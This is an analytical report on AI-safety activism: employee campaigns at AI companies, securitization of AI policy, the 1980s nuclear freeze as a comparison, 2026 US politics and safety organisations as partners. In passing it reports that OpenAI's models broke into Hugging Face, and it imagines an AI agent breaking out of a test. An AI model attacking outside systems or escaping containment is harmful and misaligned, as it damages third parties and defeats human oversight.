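In a 2016 review, *Social Activism in and Around Organizations*, Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta placed activists on a spectrum from insiders to outsiders. E-International Relations' *Why Do Some Social Movements Succeed While Others Fail?* explains that an activist's place on this spectrum depends on knowledge of the target and dependence on its resources. Employees know a great deal about their company and depend heavily on it for their salaries. Their knowledge helps them find a change the company could make cheaply, but their dependence makes them cautious about criticising it.

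Most insiders therefore seem to persuade rather than disrupt. The Association for Animal Welfare Advancement cites Briscoe as saying that 90% of the workplace changes in his research came through persuasion. That figure may be high partly because people asked for cheap changes, which are the easiest to win by asking. Kellogg Insight describes research by Katherine DeCelles, Scott Sonenshein and Brayden King in which outrage did not mobilise insiders as it does outside activists.

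AI researchers have had more leverage than most employees. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the successes of their activism between 2013 and 2019 partly to a shortage of people with their skills. Companies could not easily replace them or keep products running with only a few staff. But few of them belonged to unions, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Belfield expected universities to train more specialists, which would weaken the researchers' position unless demand grew as fast. He also cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

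Employees have an unusual mix of the four properties of a good partner. They are respectable, since the company chose to hire them. They are independent of outside radicals but not of the target. They may have little standing with outside protesters, who can see them as part of the problem. They can deliver more than the Environmental Defense Fund could offer McDonald's, because they can call off their own threat to leave. But a petition has no officers, so nobody can accept a deal on behalf of everyone who signed it.

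### Seven campaigns compared

| Company and year | Demand | Main tactics | Response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme | Letter from about 3,000 staff | Let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman | Threat by most of the staff to leave | Altman returned within days | He still runs the company |
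| Google, 2024 | End Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel | Office sit-ins | Fired the protesters | No concession |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Let former staff criticise the company | Refusal to sign, disclosure to the press | Released them from the restriction | Former staff have spoken freely since |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End work for the Israeli military | Sit-ins and a camp, alongside press reports | Fired protesters, but cut off some services to one unit | Its other Israeli contracts continued |
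| OpenAI, March 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Letter, public criticism | Kept its deal but added limits on surveillance | Lawyers doubt that the limits are enforceable |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | Letter from more than 600 staff | Signed a deal within about a day | No concession |

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage. Press reports valued Google's share at about $9 million at first, so leaving cost the company little immediate revenue. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis, and *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* (The Decoder) reports that Palantir now sells Maven. The employees' campaign got Google out of the project but did much less to stop the Pentagon from using AI in this way.

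Google's pledge resembled the temporary payments in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, since the company could withdraw it once the pressure faded. Google withdrew it in February 2025, and its executives cited global competition for AI leadership. Some Google employees had seen the weakness of case-by-case victories as early as 2018. Belfield quotes two who opposed a censored search engine for China calling the approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

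OpenAI's concession to former employees was harder to reverse. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms, and it began releasing former staff from them. OpenAI could not undo anything they then told the public. Meeting the demand also put OpenAI at no disadvantage to its rivals. The next month, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter that, as AI for Less Suffering summarises it, asked for much more, including anonymous channels for reporting risks and protection from retaliation.

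Similar sit-ins at Google and Microsoft had different results. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices over Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon held with the Israeli government. Google fired 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about fifty in all. Microsoft also fired protesters in 2025, but that September it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, after the Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, credited the Guardian's reporting and not the protests.

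A company has reason to deny that a sit-in changed its mind, so Smith's account isn't conclusive. The reporting did give Microsoft a way to make a small concession, by stopping one use that broke its own rules while keeping the rest of its business with Israel. In Gamson's terms this was closest to preemption, since the protesters got part of what they wanted but no recognition.

The clearest display of staff power in the industry was a campaign to reinstate a chief executive, rather than to demand restraint. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Many employees were also waiting for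 a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. So staff can make concessions harder to grant as well as harder to refuse. A board that wanted to slow development, but expected its researchers to leave for a faster rival, would be less able to concede than its legal powers suggest.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for "all lawful use" unless the contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Employees of its competitors Google and OpenAI supported it in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes the letter, which urged the leaders of both companies to "stand together" and refuse the same demands.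 The Decoder initially counted 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Nolan reported that the letter had nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Its staff and customers objected, and within days Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, describes new terms that would prohibit deliberate domestic surveillance, cover commercially available data such as location records, and exclude military intelligence agencies unless the parties changed the contract again. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new terms a significant improvement on surveillance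 but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons.

This was a real concession, but OpenAI gave up little by making it, because it kept the contract. It is hard to tell how much the staff contributed, because the company was also under pressure from outside. Customers had downloaded Claude enough to push it to the top of Apple's App Store chart, and critics were writing on the pavement outside OpenAI's offices. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, so the outcome evidently did not satisfy all employees.

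Google's staff had less success. On 27 April more than 600 of them asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. According to The Decoder, Google signed the contract the same day, for "any lawful government purpose", and agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The Next Web reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, complained that management had mainly responded by encouraging staff to trust it.

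Google may have conceded something smaller. The Next Web reports that the company had left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review. This could mean staff concerns have more effect through an official review of a single weapons project than through a public letter about a whole category of work. One withdrawal is weak evidence for this, particularly since the reasons for it are not public.

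The 2018 and 2026 letters made similar demands of Google, so they are worth comparing. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* cites a Reuters figure of up to $200 million for each laboratory's contract, which is a small sum for Google. The likelier difference lies in the other consequences of refusing. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without fearing official punishment. By April 2026 it had seen the government blacklist a competitor for refusing similar terms, and it had already dropped the pledge that staff could once have held it to.

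Some DeepMind employees in London then sought more durable influence. In May they asked Google to recognise two unions, which would cover about 1,000 staff, according to Fortune (2026). Middle East Eye reports that 98% of voting members in one union supported the move. The employees wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds, and some were considering "research strikes". Google turned the request down but offered to meet through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. Unlike an open letter, recognition would have given management someone to sign an agreement with.

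### A letter addressed to Washington

The largest staff letter of 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", made its request to the American government and asked nothing of the companies. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The letter warned that automated research could push AI beyond human understanding or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" such research.

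The letter does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*), and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

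Endorsing a demand on somebody else doesn't count as a concession here, because the target gives up nothing it controls and its concession cost is close to zero. The companies had also helped to make this demand, so they were unlikely to find much in it to resist. Amodei signed the letter himself, and Anthropic had already proposed a coordinated slowdown in June. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

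An endorsement can still be evidence that a company is willing to concede, as a restaurant chain's support for a desegregation law that also bound its rivals would have been. But a desegregation law set out what each restaurant had to do. The letter specifies no limit, trigger or enforcer, so a company can support it and later oppose every bill that contains one. The endorsements would start to look like a concession if the companies lobbied for a particular rule that would put them at some disadvantage, or built the means of verification before any law required it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed as chief scientist of another laboratory, wrote that he would like the companies to begin designing verification mechanisms voluntarily.

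The letter's vagueness was partly deliberate. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praises the drafters for separating preparation for a slowdown from a call to begin one, so that people who disagree about the danger could sign the same text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the chance that AI destroys civilisation. Some signatories wanted a slowdown soon, while others, like Danny Sawyer of Google, feared that trying to control the pace could do more harm than good. A stronger letter would have been a harder test of the companies' willingness to concede, but fewer people would probably have signed it.

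The letter may also help by showing people in each company how many of their rivals' staff share their worries. In an assurance game, this raises their estimate of the chance that a rival would stop too. The reassurance is small, because those staff do not decide what their companies do.

In September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes researchers at several companies discussing his posts in private chats and urging executives to pause until there were proper safeguards. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on Saturday Amodei published his essay on pacing. The timing suggests that staff had some influence. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and both men offered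 a slowdown that depended on what other companies did.

### Shares, loyalty and the sack

The July letter had far more signatories than most staff campaigns, but they were a small share of the workforce. Andrew Trask's tally, which thezvi reproduces, compares the names with employee numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The employee numbers are rough, and senior researchers signed at a higher rate than others. The 2026 signatories made no threats, whereas in 2023 more than nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave.

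Money is one reason to expect few such threats over safety. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay, and shares they already own give them a reason to want the company's value to rise. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested. But an employee who has sold enough shares can afford to resign, so Anthropic's stock market listing in November may weaken the company's hold on some staff once they can sell.

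Fear of dismissal matters too, though its strength seems to depend on tactics. Google and Microsoft fired people who occupied offices. Public criticism alone has been safer in at least two cases. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that he did not think the Pentagon deal "was worth it", and Andreas Kirsch of DeepMind said he was ashamed of Google's deal. Both still appeared as employees on the July list. They are established researchers, though, and almost a quarter of the people on that list did not give their names.

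Loyalty and self-selection are harder to measure. People who think a company is reckless are less likely to join it, and those who change their minds tend to leave. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic. When someone like him leaves, the company loses a skilled person and may be embarrassed, but there is also one less critic in its meetings. Those who remain may believe that their company is the most careful one and that slowing it would help a worse rival.

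### If AI does the research

Automation could weaken all of this leverage. Belfield's argument depends on companies being unable to replace their researchers, and the companies are now trying to build systems that do researchers' work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote beside his signature on the July letter that he no longer writes code, and that AI development might come to need "almost no human input". In AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon employees, writing about the company's workforce in general, complain that Amazon is investing in a future where it will be "easier to discard us". The conclusion that automation will reduce AI researchers' power over their own companies is inferred from these sources, none of which argues it directly.

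AI might instead increase some employees' leverage for a while. If it makes each remaining researcher much more productive, as Anthropic's staff told METR it does, the company loses more when one of them leaves. A few people who direct the automated work could then have great leverage while most of their colleagues have little. But they would also tend to be senior, well paid and close to management, so they may be the least inclined to use that leverage.

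## Governments that treat AI as a security matter

The July letter from AI company staff went to the American government because a government can slow all the companies under its authority at once. The American government's response depends partly on how its leaders see AI. If they treat it as an ordinary policy question, activists can lobby, sue and vote as they would over pensions or car safety. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics, and it makes these methods harder to use.

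### Who declares the threat and who accepts it

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it, the process has four parts:

1. Somebody, usually a person or group in authority such as a minister, declares the threat.
2. The declaration identifies something with a legitimate claim to survive. This is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the climate.
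3. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, accepts the claim.
4. The government takes measures that the audience would not normally tolerate, such as suspending civil rights or using force.

Declaring something a security threat succeeds only if it convinces the audience, and success does not depend on the size of the danger. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have suspended rights and fought wars over terrorism. In a later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), Buzan and Wæver stress the shared understanding by which a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat, whether or not it is one.

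Treating AI as a security matter can protect government decisions from activist pressure. Secrecy hides the facts activists would need to judge whether the government could concede. Executive control moves decisions from legislators and courts, where outsiders can get a hearing, to the president's staff, the intelligence agencies and the military. If officials present AI as a contest with a foreign rival, they can also accuse critics of helping that rival. This makes moderates less respectable as partners and gives the public a reason to ignore protest, so protest does the government less harm.

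### A rival's lead or the technology itself

How treating AI as a security matter affects a government's ability to concede depends on what leaders say the threat is. If they say it is a rival's lead in AI, slowing down looks like surrender and conceding becomes much harder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of this way of thinking, cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford on how it leads to the argument that regulation makes a country less safe by making it less competitive.

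If the threat is the technology itself, restraint can become a security measure. A government that feared losing control of AI could halt training runs to protect its own citizens, and might override the companies' objections.

This second version may not give activists more influence. A frightened government might put the laboratories under military control and classify their work. It could then grant the pause a movement wanted without talking to it, which Gamson calls preemption. It could also use the same powers to race in secret.

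In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations, CNN and the New York Times. The technical organisations mostly described AI as a danger to humanity. Most of the government texts either named an adversary and called for urgent action or discussed more diffuse risks that regulators could manage. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly took the second approach.

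Their counts suggest that the words used to describe AI are associated with the remedies proposed. They coded "risk" about three times as often as "threat", but "risk" appeared with "regulation" more than nine times as often (66 times versus 7). "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. The sample is small, and the wording may not influence the choice of remedy. Defence agencies, which deal with adversaries, and regulators, which manage risks, may each simply be describing AI in the terms of their existing work.

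Treating a rival's lead as the threat can also bring that lead about. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel compelled to try if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another and leave both less safe.

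### Reagan and the nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the 1980s is a good test of whether securitization insulates a government from pressure. Nuclear weapons were about as securitized as an issue can be, and officials used all three kinds of protection against the campaign.

Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, recounts how the freeze campaign began. In 1979 several peace groups were asking the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her 1980 proposal called for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Like a conditional pause, it answered the objection that the other side would get ahead.

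The nuclear freeze campaign spread quickly. Nearly a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze that autumn approved it. The organisers worked to keep the campaign respectable, and put its headquarters in St. Louis rather than with the East Coast peace groups. The campaign therefore shows how well a large moderate movement can influence a security decision, but provides little evidence about radical flanks.

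The Reagan White House took the nuclear freeze campaign seriously. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* draws on memos from Reagan's presidential library. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". That month Reagan told the public that he sympathised with people who feared nuclear war, but that only he had "all the facts necessary" to reduce the danger. The administration also formed an interdepartmental group to oppose the freeze. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* identifies it as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, whose members included the CIA, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

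In October Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. In November he blamed "foreign agents" for helping to start the movement. When challenged for evidence, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had found no sign of Soviet direction, and a declassified FBI report confirmed this in March 1983.

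The accusation seems not to have persuaded the public. Support for the freeze averaged 72% in five polls taken in 1983, almost the same as in 1982. But Reagan did not need the public's agreement to keep control of the decision. The House passed a freeze resolution in 1983, the Republican Senate rejected one, and only the president could negotiate with Moscow. Voters re-elected him in 1984, and he never agreed to a freeze.

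Historians disagree about whether the campaign changed Reagan's policy in other ways, but Wittner thinks it did. From April 1982 Reagan repeatedly said that nobody could win a nuclear war, a sharp change from his administration's earlier talk. In the autumn of 1983 he told his startled secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing and cut their arsenals.

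The public statements are weaker evidence than they look. In one of the memos Maar found, the White House aide James Cicconi recommended adopting the word "freeze" because the administration could not otherwise co-opt much of the movement. Reagan's private remark to Shultz is more convincing, since he had no public audience to please. Some conservatives thought the movement had co-opted the administration instead. Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the activist Terry Dolan made this complaint, which Wittner considers exaggerated.

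Reagan had other reasons to change. Some biographers say he had always hated nuclear weapons. Talks on missiles in Europe began in November 1981, before the freeze reached Congress, and Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, traces the debate over them to pressure from West European leaders. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* describes the scare over Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 during which a British agent inside the KGB thought the world had come "frighteningly close" to nuclear war. The major agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

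Writers on the freeze also have loyalties. Peterson (2011), in *Peace through strength*, complains that Reagan's historians play down the political threat from the freeze, while memoirs by former members dominate the movement's own history. Maar falls somewhere between these two groups. He thinks the campaign was effective but lost momentum, partly because politicians diluted the idea and partly because Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983 that promised safety without a freeze.

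There is fairly good evidence that the campaign changed what the administration said and made officials more eager to be seen negotiating. The evidence that it caused the treaties is much weaker. Treating the issue as a security matter kept activists out of the decision itself, but they could still reach the voters, legislators and allied governments whose support Reagan needed. The larger concessions came when his rival was also ready to make them.

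AI activists have borrowed the "freeze" slogan but have not yet matched the turnout of the movement they took it from. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports that a walkout on 20 October, aimed at Congress, reached 50 American cities. About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI.

### A White House that will not slow down

The Trump administration mostly sees losing the AI lead as the danger. On 4 October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which answers to Trump and his chief of staff. This is fairly pure executive control, although the force is also supposed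 to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups.

Five days earlier, Trump had signed a one-page accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Under its main terms, listed in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, and admit outside auditors. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the accord appears to have no legal force, nothing published gives the new body a role in enforcing it, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working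 with the companies instead of regulating them.

The accord's signatories are asked to provide information and access for evaluators, roughly the two easiest concessions in the earlier ranking, and several were already providing both. They are not asked to delay a release or pause training. If the administration hoped the accord would satisfy the public, it was largely disappointed, because AI was a major issue in the elections five weeks later.

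The White House seems to be unwilling rather than unable to make this concession. A president can negotiate with China, direct federal agencies and sign a law that binds every American developer. His administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a Chinese lead would be intolerable. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Supporters argue that such sales keep China dependent on American technology, so the policy may be sincere. But if the administration can accept helping its rival this much, it can probably accept a few weeks' delay at home.

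The administration has a domestic version of the charge of helping a rival, based on ties to donors. Leicht wrote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that senior officials were tracking who funded AI safety groups and readily dismissed advice they could link to the field's major donors. The government's most forceful measure so far was to label a company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk.

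### Money and votes in the midterms

The technology industry is divided, and both sides spent heavily on the November elections. The figures for money spent and candidates elected come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| Network | What it wants | Main backers | Spent | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter oversight of AI | Anthropic and other AI safety advocates | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
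| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the network that favors stricter regulation. OpenAI's Brockman funded opponents of strict regulation in the same year that he called for limits on superintelligence. But Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites a New York Times report that he withdrew a further $25 million in September.

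The win rates are weak evidence of which side persuaded voters, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and won, even though Public First spent $15 million for him. Two others who wrote state AI laws, California's Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, won seats in the House.

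Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, by Lau and colleagues' count. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who ally themselves with the industry.

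It is less clear that voters want AI companies to slow down. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists the worries candidates raised as lost jobs, rising electricity bills near data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Congress could respond to all three without slowing the most advanced research. Leicht had warned that many laws would satisfy people who want AI regulation without making AI much safer. Such laws are easier for politicians to concede than what the safety movement wants.

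### What the new Congress can grant

From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. They have promised to investigate chip exports, safety incidents at AI companies and the administration's ties to the industry. Some Republicans are also interested. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Inquiries can force companies to disclose what they would rather keep secret, which weakens one of the protections that securitization offers, but they cannot make anyone slow down.

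A law is much harder to pass. Senate Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. So the election did much more to change Congress's willingness to concede than its ability to do so.

The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The bill covers only developers whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version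 would also make companies disclose recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and without his support the bill may lose the Republican votes it needs.

The Democrats are also divided. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a smaller cross-party group, may be easier to work with. More than two dozen House members have joined it, and it plans to write bills and help Congress respond quickly to accidents.

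Both parties agree most readily about China. Their leaders in the House support adding restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers. These measures are meant to keep a rival from taking the lead, but they could also make restraint at home easier, since an American company with a longer lead can pause for longer without falling behind. They could also make China less willing to agree to a joint pause.

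### States that can regulate but not negotiate

States have gone further than Congress. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A state law applies to every developer that does business in the state, so it removes the disadvantage of adopting the same safeguards alone. But no state can bind developers in China or offer them anything in return.

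The federal government has tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order in December 2025, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement in July 2026, none of which is a statute. The order told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill.

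Pressure can work without a statute, though. Colorado passed one of the broadest state AI laws in 2024, but replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department sued and before any court had ruled. Also in 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a technology trade group's request for a veto. States evidently differ in how much federal and industry pressure they will withstand.

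Support for state authority crosses party lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, while Washington dealt with national and international risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, takes a similar view. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew an earlier version this year.

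Activists in the United States therefore have many officials willing to listen but few who can slow AI development, much as Kitschelt found with nuclear power. Deadlock helped the opponents of nuclear plants, but it leaves AI companies free to carry on.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union can make safeguards a condition of selling AI in its market, as its AI Act already does. It can also withdraw some of what it has granted. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Union cannot order an American company to stop training a model in America, but the size of its market gives it some leverage over what companies build.

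A British government with a majority in Parliament could pass a law quickly, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Britain's main contribution so far is its AI Security Institute, which tests new models and publishes some of the results. This work imposes no restraint, but it gives other governments evidence for restraint.

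China's leaders are probably the most able to halt AI work at home and the least pressured by lawful protest. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable some humanlike AI agents before new rules took effect in July 2026. The companies were conceding to the state, and activists had no visible part in it.

Only the United States and China together could remove most of the constraint created by the AI race between countries. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. American officials call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government had promised to slow AI development.

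The two sides may also mean different things by safety. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appeared near each other in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with robustness and reliability in the American texts, and with health in the European ones. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most closely associated with stability. Word patterns are an indirect guide to policy, and the American texts included Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has since revoked. The difference could still matter for an incident channel, because an American official might expect a report when an AI agent breaks out of a test, while a Chinese official might be more concerned about a chatbot that spreads unrest.

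## AI safety organizations as partners for companies and governments

When McDonald's wanted help with its waste, it could choose the Environmental Defense Fund over the groups picketing its restaurants. AI companies and governments have a similar choice among organisations that worry about advanced AI. These do four main kinds of work:

- Evaluators test AI models and check what companies claim about them. They include METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats.
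- Policy groups study possible laws or lobby for them. They include GovAI, a research centre that began at Oxford University; the Center for AI Safety; Encode, which began as a youth movement; and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington.
- Campaigners try to create public or political pressure. They include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI.
- State institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models for governments.

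The categories overlap. Goodfire is a company that sells a product, and the Future of Life Institute both surveys AI companies and campaigns against what they do.

### Scoring the candidates

A group can make a demand that companies reject and still get some access to them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI, which inspired PauseAI's main demand. Two years later OpenAI was still answering the institute's questions. In its replies, published in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes as outside testers it had worked with.

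ControlAI holds no demonstrations and has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI holds demonstrations but keeps them lawful. According to Transformer, PauseAI says the founders of Stop AI set up their own group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. The split made PauseAI a more respectable partner, but PauseAI also lost whatever influence it had over the people most willing to break the law.

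The Center for AI Safety has protected its respectability in a similar way. It organised a 2023 statement on AI risk that Altman supported. In 2025 it hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement, then quickly parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks.

The scores below are judgements based on this kind of evidence. "Independence" means independence from radicals. Independence from the companies also matters, but mainly because it affects a group's standing with protesters, who have little reason to trust a group that depends on the company they are protesting against.

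| Candidate | Respectability | Independence | Standing | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | High: AI companies invite them in | High: they organise no protests | Low: they have no members | Low: they have no protests to call off |
| GovAI | High: it is a research centre | High: it organises no protests | Low: it speaks only for its researchers | Low: it has no protests to call off |
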